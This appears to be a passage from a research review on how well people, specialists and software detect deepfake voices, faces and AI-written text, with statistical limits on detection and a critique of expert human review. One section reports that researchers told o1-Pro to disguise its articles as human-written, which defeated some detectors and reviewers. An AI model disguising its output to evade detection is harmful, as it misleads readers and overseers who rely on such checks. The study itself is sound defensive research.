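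Terblanche, Harrison and Gully (2021), in *Human spoofing detection performance on degraded speech*, tested 165 listeners, some of whom had linguistic training. Each judged 32 clips, some clean and others with restaurant noise or the distortions of a mobile or internet call. The fakes came from three text-to-speech systems in the 2019 collection. Listeners were right 56% of the time overall. Linguists did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Some of the linguists may have specialised in grammar and never analysed a recording.

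The degraded clips resemble forensic evidence more closely than studio speech does. Listeners mistook the two poorer systems for human speakers about 20% of the time in clean audio and about 45% in restaurant noise. The best system sounded at least as human as genuine speech in every condition. Terblanche and colleagues conclude that critical listening alone is no longer enough, and leave open whether trained linguists could succeed with a full auditory and acoustic analysis.

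*Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) tested two forensic voice examiners in English and in Czech, the language of their casework. The fakes came from YourTTS, an older open-source system, and ElevenLabs. On fully synthetic recordings, the examiners' combined hit rate fell from 94% for YourTTS to 65% for ElevenLabs in English, and from 84% to 63% in Czech. Because the rate also fell in Czech, working in a second language can't fully explain the drop in English.

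The averages hide a large difference between the examiners. In Czech, Examiner A classified every genuine sentence correctly but missed most of the fully synthetic ElevenLabs sentences. Examiner B caught all of these fakes but called most genuine sentences synthetic. If both judged the same number of fakes, the combined rate of 63% implies that Examiner A caught about 26%.

The two examiners may have been about equally good at hearing a difference. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% don't give a usable d′, but suppose that Examiner A's true false-alarm rate was 2%, and that Examiner B's true rates were 98% for hits and 60% for false alarms. Their d′ values would then be about 1.4 and 1.8, with opposite biases. Those biases would matter in court, because Examiner A would accept many clones as genuine and Examiner B would cast doubt on most authentic recordings.

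It is hard to tell whether these examiners did better than the public. The comparison with 82 non-experts who heard the same English recordings uses the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged items that are fake. The non-experts scored 0.92 for YourTTS and 0.48 for ElevenLabs. But F1 does not count genuine speech correctly accepted. If half the items are fake, someone who calls everything fake scores 0.67, so a very suspicious examiner could beat the public on F1 without being better at telling real from fake. The researchers caution that this is not a comparison of populations.

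General technical knowledge also seems to help only a little. Among the 1,768 participants in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), self-rated IT experts were about four percentage points more accurate than the rest.

### Teaching phonetic cues to people and software

Sociolinguists at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, listened to real and fake clips and picked five "expert-defined linguistic features" to check: pitch, pauses, breathing, overall sound quality, and the burst of air that releases consonants such as p and t.

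In *Linguistically Augmented Audio Speech Data (LinguAS)* (Keaton, Khanjani and colleagues, 2026), a linguistics professor and two graduate students marked whether each of five features sounded abnormal in more than 800 clips. A simple statistical model then used only these marks to classify 134 clips it had not trained on, with an AUC of 0.85, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.5. Adding the marks to three standard detectors from 2021 improved all of them, and it improved newer networks too.

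The marks contain information, but the experts had to listen to every clip, including those in the final test, and software only combined their judgements. The comparison with detectors also gave the experts an advantage, because 731 training clips are plenty for a model with five inputs but very few for a neural network. The collection included human impersonators and replayed recordings as well as synthetic speech, so the AUC doesn't specifically measure the detection of clones. Many of the generators were also several years old.

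The three linguists disagreed only four times, which is remarkable for such impressionistic judgements. If they knew or could easily guess which clips were fake, this may have influenced what they heard as abnormal.

Sound quality is a particularly risky cue because people now use AI to clean up genuine recordings. In the IAFPA abstracts, Sagasti, Kelly and Alexander report using a commercial AI tool to remove echo from 24 real recordings. In the representation that a detector might use, the cleaned recordings fell between untouched speech and clones. They had also seen commercial and open-source detectors mistake cleaned recordings for clones in practice. A phonetician who treats processed-sounding speech as suspicious could make the same mistake.

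Teaching the five features to ordinary listeners didn't make them more accurate. In *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features*, Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues (2024) tested 129 students before and after a 15-to-20-minute lesson, with a month between stages. A smaller control group read an article about deepfakes instead. Everyone judged 4 real and 16 fake clips and could answer "unsure".

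The trained students' accuracy rose by one percentage point, which was not statistically significant, while the control group's rose by a significant four points. This doesn't show that the article worked better than the lesson, because four points is less than one clip in 20 and the treatments were assigned to whole classes rather than to individuals at random.

Trained students became a little less likely to answer "unsure", and Bhalli and colleagues report that they got better at classifying clips they had been unsure about. But "unsure" counted as wrong, so any other answer could only raise the score on those clips. On the second test, the students correctly identified 85% of the fakes among these clips and about 20% of the real ones. If they called the remaining real clips fake, their d′ was only about 0.2. They had mostly become more inclined to call clips fake, as Bhalli and colleagues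 also suspect.

One short lesson is a poor substitute for years of phonetic training, so its failure doesn't show that the cues are useless. Listeners can easily learn that abnormal pauses are suspicious, but they may need more training to judge whether a particular pause is abnormal.

### What software could do without the expert

The findings about the five features and the results from the three phoneticians depend on what experts heard, but the vowel results depend much less on listening. Yang and colleagues used one program to transcribe the speech, another to locate each sound and a third to measure the formants, then checked the transcriptions and alignments by hand. Designing such a method takes phonetic knowledge, and somebody has to catch its errors, but no expert has to hear that a voice is fake.

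Other researchers are automating the comparison. *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes software that splits a recording into individual speech sounds and compares them with genuine speech from the supposed speaker. In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) also analyse speech sounds and pauses, to show people why a detector flagged a recording. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a separate model, called an "expert", for each kind of synthesis error, and each model outputs a log-likelihood ratio.

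Phoneticians may still be needed to explain the evidence. Yang and colleagues argue that courts require reasoning that lawyers can challenge, and that deep-learning detectors have not been accepted as decisive evidence because they are opaque. An expert can explain what a vowel measurement means and whether the speaker's accent could account for it. But a clear explanation can still be wrong, which is a reason to establish the error rate of phonetic evidence before using it.

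Likelihood ratios could also provide a common scale for people and software. In *Eliciting and evaluating likelihood ratios for speaker recognition by human listeners*, Hughes, Llamas and Kettig (2022) obtained similar scores from non-experts who compared pairs of voices. For cloned speech, Otero-Gonzalez and colleagues report in the IAFPA abstracts combining a neural network with the pooled judgements of 54 listeners on the 80 Spanish and Japanese clips described earlier. The combination did better than either alone, with an AUC of 0.84, but its Cllr of 0.71 is weak by the standard Yang and colleagues used. Most of these listeners had no linguistic training, so the result doesn't show what phoneticians would add.

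The full forensic method, with repeated listening, measurements and a genuine recording for comparison, has no published error rate for cloned voices. *Developing a forensic methodology for deepfake audio detection* (Bartle, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) states that experts have no established and validated framework for questions about deepfakes. In this project, run by London's Metropolitan Police and the University of York, researchers have begun by listening to real and fake recordings for features that may help tell them apart. They plan to measure those features, test them on new recordings and combine the results with automatic detectors.

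Those tests should compare phoneticians with ordinary listeners and a detector, using recordings that include noisy phone calls and genuine speech that AI has cleaned up. They would also need more than two or three phoneticians, since the Czech results could have looked like extreme caution or extreme suspicion if only one examiner had taken part.

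## What better generators do to human and machine detection

Newer generators don't always make fakes harder to detect. In a comparison of five face generators, people did worst on the oldest, from 2020, and much better on two from 2024 and 2025. Commercial voice-cloning systems fooled listeners most often, but some other recent systems were no more convincing than older ones. Most image detectors lose some accuracy on images from the newest generators. In theory, a generator could become so good that people and software could only guess, but current image generators seem well short of that.

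### Faces from five generators

In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people online and randomly assigned each to one face generator. StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD are generative adversarial networks (GANs). Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a diffusion model that anyone can download, and the GPT-5 faces came from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Before any training, participants judged ten single images and picked the real photograph in each of ten pairs.

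| Generator | Released | Kinds of visible error, out of 18 | Accuracy, single images | Accuracy, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 13 | 57% | 62% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 13 | 65% | 67% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 16 | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 15 | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 5 | 78% | 85% |

The error counts come from a separate inspection of 100 faces per generator. The GPT-5 faces had no misshapen teeth, mismatched earrings or glasses that merged into the skin, yet people detected them far more often than StyleGAN2 faces. Guo and colleagues attribute the higher detection rate to an overly perfect look, which more than half of the GPT-5 faces had and untrained viewers can notice at a glance. By contrast, StyleGAN3 faces often have small oval or diamond-shaped patterns in the skin that are hard to see without enlarging the picture.

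People's success at detecting GPT-5 faces may therefore be fragile. If OpenAI changed the default style, or a user found a prompt that avoided it, viewers would have few visible errors to find.

The single-image scores are rough because each rests on only about five fakes. *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces* (Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg, 2022) found that accuracy on individual images ranged from 30% to 85% in a test of StyleGAN2 faces and photographs, so a few unusually easy faces could shift a generator's score considerably. But the generators ranked in the same order on the pairs, which used different faces, so the large gap between the StyleGAN faces and the two newest sets is probably real.

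Other results suggest that recent AI portraits can be easy to detect. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 adults photographs and AI versions of them made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%. The participants were volunteers and mostly young, which probably raised the average, since accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties.

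How researchers choose the fakes can affect detection scores as much as which generator they use. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the photographs, but their accuracy on individual generated images ranged from 32% to 99%. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão selected difficult images from the generator Midjourney, and 165 people averaged only 54%.

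*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes an earlier trend in which faces from newer techniques deceived people more often. The five generators Guo and colleagues tested don't continue that trend, although GPT-5 faces were harder to detect than those from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Voices from 138 systems

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* reports the largest comparison of voice generators, an online game in which players made 35,532 judgements of real recordings and clips from 138 systems. Players could replay each clip, and after answering they learned whether they were right and how a detector had classified it. The commercial systems included ElevenLabs, Resemble AI and Cartesia Sonic (Müller and Choong, *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, 2026).

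| Kind of system | Fakes called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Autoregressive language models | 65.9% | 0.77 |
| Older sequence-to-sequence models | 75.4% | 1.05 |
| Flow-matching models | 76.8% | 1.09 |

Autoregressive models produce speech by predicting each piece from the ones before it. Sequence-to-sequence models convert text into a sequence of sound features, while flow-matching models gradually transform noise into speech. Flow matching is newer than sequence-to-sequence modeling, but listeners detected clips from both about equally often, so a recent design doesn't guarantee a convincing voice.

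Players also called 35.9% of the real recordings fake, which the d′ values take into account. The game deliberately played difficult fakes more often, which lowered the hit rates. If players caught 50% of one system's clips and 90% of another's, this weighting would give an average of about 57% instead of 70%.

The detector was right 94.5% of the time overall. The paper's abstract describes this as its accuracy "across all conditions", but it was right on only 83.7% of clips from autoregressive models and 84.7% of those from diffusion models. Its accuracy exceeded 99% on four of the ten families of systems. Müller and Choong's team had trained it on public and internal data, which may have included clips from some of the systems used in the game.

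A similar game in 2021 had used 13 older systems. Between the two games, the hit rate barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 27.3% to 35.9%. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* interprets this as growing suspicion of real speech, not a loss of ability to hear faults. However, the rates imply that d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, so listeners also got worse at telling real from fake. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes in the later game. The real recordings came from different collections, which may account for part of the decline.

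### Detectors on newer image generators

*AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) offers a realistic test of whether detectors keep up with new generators. It puts 36 generators in order of release, and detectors are trained on older ones and tested on later ones.

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports results for five detectors trained on the same data. The newest 14 of its 33 generators include GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v7. The table shows average AUCs. Those for the 19 older generators are calculated from the published averages.

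| Detector | 19 older generators | 14 newest generators |
|---|---|---|
| FOX | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.958 | 0.856 |
| B-Free | 0.937 | 0.888 |
| RINE | 0.870 | 0.837 |
| SPAI | 0.820 | 0.825 |

Four of the five did worse on the newer generators, but none fell close to chance. The researchers who made this comparison also developed FOX, so other teams may not get such good results with it.

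Detection of images in circulation shows a similar decline. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested detectors on 10,866 AI-generated images that had received Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X add to posts. From 2023 to 2025, the detectors caught a steadily smaller share of the fakes, while their false-alarm rates stayed fairly stable.

Detectors also improve, so existing fakes can become easier to detect. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 general-purpose AI models on 198 of the portraits that Kim and Kim had shown to people. The best of the 14 models tested in June 2026 only matched adults in their twenties and thirties. About four weeks later, OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties.

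Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 fakes but also flagged 22.7% of the real photographs as fake, so its accuracy was 88.6%. Its sensitivity (d′) was 3.4, compared with about 2.3 for people in their twenties, and would give an accuracy of about 96% with no bias towards either answer. The photographs were public, and some may have been in the models' training data. Across six runs with different labelled examples, the models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the images.

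People caught 80.4% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88.9% of the Imagen 3 portraits, and 15 of the 19 models also did worse on ChatGPT-4o.

### Training people to find visible errors

*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) compared trained participants with a control group. All 184 participants judged 16 faces, half of them fake. About half of the participants then learned to examine a face region by region and look for errors, such as odd skin texture or incomplete glasses, while the others could take a five-minute break. Everyone then judged another 16 faces.

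| Second half of the test | Control group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2-based fakes called fake | 23.9% | 63.2% |
| Diffusion fakes called fake | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| Real faces called fake | 21.6% | 36.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 68.3% | 71.1% |

The trained group's lead of 2.8 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Training helped people catch more fakes but also led them to reject more real faces. On the StyleGAN2-based faces, d′ rose from about 0.1 to 0.7, so participants seem to have learned something useful. On the diffusion faces, d′ was about 2.2 without training and 2.0 with it. Each of these comparisons used only four fakes, so the results could differ with other images.

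Training viewers to spot visible errors becomes less useful as generators stop making those errors. Suppose viewers learn to reject faces whose earrings seem mismatched, and this leads them to reject 30% of a generator's faces and 5% of real photographs. If a new generator draws earrings well enough that viewers reject only 5% of its faces, the rule no longer helps them tell fake from real, but viewers who follow it will still reject 5% of real photographs.

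Guo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. One group watched a five-minute video about errors from all five generators and answered ten practice questions. The other group had a shorter lesson that covered only the generator they would see. The table gives the change in accuracy on single images, in percentage points.

| Generator | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
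| StyleGAN2 | +11.1 | +10.4 |
| StyleGAN3 | +6.7 | +14.1 |
| GRAM-HD | +4.5 | +13.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −6.8 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | +0.6 | +11.9 |

The study had no untrained group and used different images before and after training, so practice or easier images could explain some of the gains. The comparison between the two kinds of training is more reliable because both groups saw the same images. General training did not improve accuracy on GPT-5 faces and reduced it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces because participants rejected more real photographs. Training on the generator that made the faces worked much better, but outside an experiment people seldom know which generator made a suspicious picture.

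The improvement seems to last. When 342 participants returned five months later, Guo and colleagues found no significant decline in accuracy. Some of the images were repeated from the earlier test, but results on new images were similar. Remembering what errors to look for helps only while generators keep making them, and Rehman and colleagues expect their guidelines will need updating. The same limit applies to the super-recognizers who learned to look for flaws in StyleGAN3 faces.

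Bray and colleagues gave some of their 280 participants advice on flaws in unselected StyleGAN2 faces, but the advice, like most tips of this kind, did not significantly improve accuracy.

Listeners in the voice game improved a little with feedback. Accuracy was 67.0% in their first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15, and it levelled off after about 20. Some of this difference may be because better listeners kept playing.

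### A limit on every detector

Every detector, human or machine, must find some difference between real and generated files. In *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, Agarwal and Varshney (2019) treated detection as a statistical test between two sources and related its error rate to the quality of the generator. If half the files are real and half are generated, a detector that finds no difference between them will be right half the time on average.

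Any fixed rule for detecting fakes amounts to a list, L, of the files it would call fake. Let Q(L) be the share of generated files on the list, which is the hit rate, and P(L) the share of real files on it, which is the false-alarm rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on fakes and the accuracy on real files:

balanced accuracy = ½ Q(L) + ½ [1 − P(L)] = ½ + ½ [Q(L) − P(L)]

The best rule is therefore the one with the largest gap between its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. The total variation distance, TV, is defined as the largest gap that any list can achieve. It is 0 if every file is equally likely to come from either source and 1 if the two sources never produce the same file. Replacing the gap with TV gives the limit:

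best balanced accuracy = ½ + TV/2

Suppose there are only four kinds of file:

| Kind of file | Share of real files | Share of generated files |
|---|---|---|
| W | 40% | 30% |
| X | 30% | 20% |
| Y | 20% | 30% |
| Z | 10% | 20% |

The best rule is to call a file fake if its kind is more common among generated files than among real ones, which here means Y and Z. This catches 50% of the fakes and flags 30% of the real files, so the total variation distance is 0.2 and the balanced accuracy is 60%. Nobody who has only the file can achieve a higher balanced accuracy, however skilled they are.

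AUC has a similar limit. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) explains that the hit rate can never exceed the false-alarm rate plus TV. Applying this at every possible cut-off, and remembering that a hit rate can't exceed 100%, gives

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves this for any two sources, so it applies to images and voices as well as text. When TV is 0.2, AUC can be at most 0.68. For the four kinds of file above, the best possible AUC is lower, at 0.61. A detector can reach 0.68 only if a fifth of the generated files could never be real, a fifth of the real files could never be generated, and the rest are equally common in both.

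If a generator reproduced real files perfectly, TV would be 0. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* that no detector could then do better than always guessing the more common class. They call the contest unwinnable because generators can keep approaching this point, but they don't prove that any generator will reach it.

The AUC limit can also be used to calculate the minimum TV from a detector's score. FOX's average AUC of 0.934 on the 14 newest generators implies an average TV of at least 0.64, so an ideal detector would have a balanced accuracy of at least 82% on those images. Some of the difference between the real and generated files may come from how the researchers collected them, so TV could be smaller for images that people see online.

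### Perception, imperfect software and outside knowledge

An ideal detector with the whole file can't do worse than one limited to what a person perceives, because it can ignore the extra detail and apply the person's rule. Suppose a viewer can't distinguish W from Y in the table above. Together they make up 60% of both real and generated files, so seeing one of them doesn't help the viewer tell real from generated. Only X and Z still help, so TV falls to 0.1 and the viewer's best possible accuracy is 55% instead of 60%.

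A generator can fool people completely while leaving traces that software could find, as with the StyleGAN2 faces that fooled students but not a neural network. If people can detect a fake from the file alone, an ideal detector can too. The same is true of super-recognizers, lip readers and phoneticians, who may perceive more than other people but can't extract more information than the file contains.

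Real detectors can perform far worse than an ideal one. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, tested 271 people and ten detectors dating from 2018 to 2023 on the same silent five-second videos. People's averaged ratings had a mean AUC of 0.93 across the groups of fakes, while the best detector averaged 0.72. Videos from AniFaceDiff, a 2024 diffusion system, were the easiest for people and the hardest for the detectors, with AUCs of 0.99 for people's averaged ratings and 0.49 for the average detector. A typical individual would have scored lower, because the human results combined about 17 ratings per video, but they show that the videos contained plenty of evidence that the detectors missed.

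Shrinking or compressing files can only reduce the information available to an ideal detector, provided real and generated files go through the same process. In one of Aczel and colleagues' experiments, detectors were more accurate on medical images of 128 by 128 pixels than on those of 32 by 32. The larger images gave the detectors more detail and were also harder for the generator to make convincing.

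More files from the same source make detection easier. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that TV grows with the number of samples, even if each is hard to judge alone. Suppose an account posts 25 unrelated pictures, either all real or all from the generator in the table. The best rule flags about half of the generated pictures and 30% of the real ones. If an analyst calls the account fake when the rule flags at least ten pictures, balanced accuracy rises from 60% for a single picture to about 85% for the account.

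The limit also applies only to evidence in the file. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) suggests that a detector could use the meaning of a text as "side information". The same idea applies to a recorded call in which a company director appears to authorise a payment. Even if the cloned voice is perfect, a colleague who was with the director at the time can know the call was fake. That takes no special skill with voices, and software with access to the director's calendar could make the same check.

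## The case for and against relying on expert human oversight

The argument for relying on expert reviewers has five premises:

1. Some people detect synthetic media better than others.
2. Those people beat detectors, or add something that detectors lack.
3. Their skill holds up in working conditions.
4. There are enough of them for the volume of material.
5. Their skill will survive better generators.

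If all five are true, expert review is a dependable safeguard. People clearly differ in skill, and in at least one field a panel of experts has matched the best software. The argument is much weaker on working conditions. Fakes are usually rare, so even a good reviewer raises far more false alarms than correct ones.

### Choosing the reviewers

The specialists' known advantages are mostly small. Super-recognizers beat motivated controls by about seven percentage points at detecting generated portraits, and nobody has shown a clear advantage for lip readers or forensic phoneticians.

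Choosing reviewers by a related skill can also overlook good candidates, even for work much closer to that skill than detecting synthetic media. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* covers all roughly 18,000 officers the Berlin Police employed in 2021 and tests them on authentic police material. Officers who qualified as super-recognizers in laboratory tests did better as a group, but those tests had limited sensitivity for individuals.

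As with generated portraits, an agency can get round this by testing candidates on fakes like those they will meet at work.

### Frequent users of AI writing tools

The best evidence that experts can compete with software comes from text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) took 150 articles from American publications and had AI models write a counterpart to each. They first hired five people to judge the articles. One of the five, who edited AI-written text every day, made almost no mistakes, so they recruited four more people with similar experience.

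On the first 60 articles, these five experts caught 92.7% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written ones, for a d′ of about 3.2. Four people who did not use AI for writing had a d′ of about 0.1, which is close to guessing, but they felt nearly as confident as the experts.

Russell and colleagues then made the task harder by switching models, paraphrasing the AI articles, and finally telling OpenAI's o1-Pro to make its writing seem human. The table shows the percentage of AI articles caught in each batch of 30.

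| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five experts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Weakest expert | 86.7 | 100 | 93.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Pangram, best version | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 96.7 | 100 | 76.7 | 46.7 |
| Binoculars | 100 | 93.3 | 60.0 | 73.3 | 6.7 |

The experts' majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles. The best detector, a commercial product called Pangram, missed one AI article and wrongly flagged four human ones, so it did about as well as the experts. The commercial detector GPTZero and the open-source detector Binoculars did much worse on disguised text.

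Russell and colleagues conclude that hiring experts is viable, especially when the stakes are high and somebody has to explain the decision. That is a fair conclusion for a panel of five, but the individual experts' accuracies ranged from about 79% to 96%, compared with 98% for the Pangram software. An organisation that hired any one of them would have done better with Pangram.

This is still a serious counterexample to the view that people can't keep up with machines. The experts outperformed most detectors without any training or feedback during the experiment. The main reservations are that there were only five experts and that the models date from 2024.

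### Practice or talent?

A copywriter who uses a chatbot every day sees thousands of replies and knows that each is AI-written, while most people who hear a cloned voice never learn that it was cloned. The experts noticed words that the models overuse, formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. People without this experience tended to suspect any unusual word or neutral tone.

The experiment can't show that practice was the cause, because the experts worked in jobs such as editing and may also have been unusually good readers. To separate the effects of practice and reading skill, researchers would need to test skilled editors who have never used AI, or give ordinary readers several months of practice.

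Experiments on faces suggest that training matters at least as much as talent. On single StyleGAN3 faces, five minutes of training raised sensitivity (d′) by slightly more than the gap between untrained super-recognizers and volunteers with average face recognition. But in the comparison of five face generators, general training did little to improve detection of faces from the newest ones.

The writing experts' skill carried over better from one model to another. Most of them caught Claude's articles as easily as ChatGPT's, including three who had never used Claude. Perhaps chatbots from different companies write alike, while image generators make different kinds of error. One expert without experience of Claude struggled, catching 80% of its articles and wrongly flagging 30% of the human ones in that batch. This expert relied heavily on a list of typical AI words and didn't know which of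 them Claude used most.

Players of the large voice game soon stopped improving, so practice doesn't always make people experts. An obvious next experiment would compare super-recognizers with people who use image generators every day.

### When fakes are rare

Trained super-recognizers identified 64% of the StyleGAN3 faces they were shown one at a time. They had almost no bias toward answering "real" or "fake", so they must have called about 36% of real faces fake. At these rates, a reviewer checking 10,000 files, 1% of them fake, would catch about 64 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag about 3,600 real files.

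| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake files | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Genuine files | 3,564 | 6,336 | 9,900 |

Of the 3,628 files the reviewer flags, 64 (about 1.8%) are fake. Any file had a 1% chance of being fake before the review, so a flag raises that chance only slightly.

It helps to work in odds. Each flag multiplies the odds that a file is fake by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

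0.64 / 0.36 ≈ 1.78

Before review, the odds that a file is fake are 1 to 99. If reviewers made independent errors, eight of them would have to flag a file unanimously before it was as likely to be fake as genuine. Only about 3% of fakes would get all eight flags.

A more cautious reviewer, with the same sensitivity but a false-alarm rate of 1%, would still flag 99 genuine files and would catch only about five of the 100 fakes.

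Defenders of expert review can answer that a detector should screen files before experts see them. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the fakes and flags 5% of the genuine files. It refers 585 files, of which 90 (15%) are fake. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the detector's, the reviewer labels as fake about 58 of these fakes and 178 of the genuine files, so 24% of the files labelled fake really are. But the reviewer also releases 32 fakes that the detector had caught.

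This arrangement would work with much better reviewers. People as accurate as the writing experts in their first test would confirm as fake about 84 of the 90 fakes and 20 of the 495 genuine files, so about four in five of those files would actually be fake. No specialist in faces, lips or voices has yet shown that level of skill on current fakes.

### Hurried and distracted reviewers

Reviewers' hit rates can also fall when conditions change. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva tested 180 ordinary viewers in each of five conditions. The viewers watched silent 12-second clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge and learned after each answer whether they were right. Half the clips were fake in every condition except one.

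| Condition | Fakes caught | Main change from baseline | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.3% | | 84% |
| Only one video in five fake | 54.8% | Much more reluctant to answer "fake" | 82% |
| Two seconds of video | 65.3% | Less sensitive and more reluctant | 82% |
| Blurred, compressed video | 65.5% | Much less sensitive | 72% |
| Counting digits at the same time | 67.4% | Less sensitive | 80% |

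When fakes were rare, viewers caught far fewer of them, although their ability to tell fake from real hardly changed. They had learned that "real" was usually the right answer, so they required stronger evidence before calling something fake. This is sensible if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible, but dangerous if a missed fake does much more harm than a false alarm.

An agency could counteract this by slipping known fakes into the queue and telling reviewers when they miss one. Poor video is harder to deal with because it removes evidence that neither extra effort nor a different cut-off can restore.

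Josephs and colleagues found that majority votes were more reliable than individual judgments. But the majority's 82% accuracy when fakes were rare may overstate its ability to spot them. If one in five of the pooled videos was fake, calling every video real would have been right 80% of the time.

To make faults easier to see, experimenters also used software to exaggerate the odd movements in fake faces, which made the faces ripple and warp. Viewers then caught 93% to 95% of the fakes in all five conditions. But the experimenters distorted every fake and no real videos, so viewers could identify the fakes by the distortion alone. A system in real use would distort some genuine videos and miss some fakes.

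In a further experiment, 298 people could revise their answers after seeing advice that was always correct. Confident people were less likely to change their minds, whether or not their first answers were right. A specialist praised for an exceptional gift might be especially hard to correct. People can also make the opposite mistake and follow a detector when it is wrong, as some viewers did with the fake videos of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin.

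These participants were all ordinary viewers, so specialists might perform better. But rare cases also led to more errors in Davis's face-matching experiments.

### How police and border agencies use super-recognizers

Police forces already employ super-recognizers, but mainly to identify people. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Super-recognizers*, London's Metropolitan Police had 20 of them study security footage of the 2011 riots. They identified more than 600 suspects, over 70% of whom were convicted. The force set up a permanent unit, and police in Germany, Australia, Austria, Switzerland and the United States now use super-recognizers too.

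The super-recognizers provided leads that other officers could check, and the convictions came after police had obtained physical evidence and confessions. A reviewer's suspicion that a recording is fake can also be a useful lead, even if the reviewer is often wrong, provided somebody checks it before making a decision.

Border agencies have a more direct reason to want people who can detect fakes. Many European countries let applicants supply their own passport photographs, and in a 2022 study, border officers accepted nearly a third of the morphs they saw. Frøy Løvåsdal, an adviser at Norway's National Police Directorate who worked on the passport experiment, sees super-recognizers mainly as mentors who could help improve training for other staff. She expects agencies will eventually have to consider testing for the ability when they hire.

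Christoph Busch, another of the researchers, recommends that algorithms handle most of the work and people step in when the software's result is uncertain. But Løvåsdal told Norwegian SciTech News that really good morphs are almost impossible for people or current algorithms to detect.

Giving reviewers more time may help less than expected. In a talk covered by Biometric Update, Meike Ramon reported that people who took longer over deepfake videos were less accurate. Hard videos probably take longer to judge, so this doesn't show that hurrying would improve accuracy.

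### Numbers of experts

Super-recognizers are not especially scarce. If they make up about 2% of the population, a police force the size of Berlin's would have around 360. The difficulty is the number of files to check. Someone who spent five seconds on each picture and worked six hours a day could judge 4,320 a day. A website that received a million pictures a day would need about 230 such people, or nearly 1,400 if it wanted six opinions on each.

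Phonetic analysis is slow. A phonetician who spent half a day on each recording would get through about 450 a year. That may be enough for court cases, but it is far too few for checking phone calls to a bank.

Russell and colleagues spent $865 on each of five experts to judge 300 articles, or about $14 per article in total. A newspaper could easily afford that before publishing a leaked document, but a social network could not afford it for every post. Software can choose which posts to send to experts, but they won't see any fakes it fails to refer. Panels of ordinary viewers are another option, since they did very well on face-swap videos and are far easier to recruit.

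### Keeping up with new generators

Experts can detect synthetic media only through differences between real and generated files, so a generator that left no differences would defeat them. Some people in the industry think generators are close to that point. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an October 2026 meeting of US evidence rulemakers at which Devin Norder of Meta said that humans cannot distinguish media made by recent models from authentic material. Shira Anderson of OpenAI doubted that any scientific method could detect AI images in the future.

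People caught about 80% of the portraits that ChatGPT-4o made in July 2025, so Norder's claim is too strong for some current pictures. Detectors still do far better than chance on the newest image generators, though Anderson's prediction may turn out to be right. Both companies also work on labels for AI content, and these labels will matter more if detection fails.

The more immediate risk is that an expert loses the skill without noticing. The weakest of the writing experts caught every Claude article, then 5 of 30 from o1-Pro, and then none of the disguised ones. Russell and colleagues attribute this to relying too much on signs of informality. The five experts' average confidence on o1-Pro was 4.21 out of 5, only slightly below the 4.48 for the previous batch, so an employer relying on their confidence would have had little warning.

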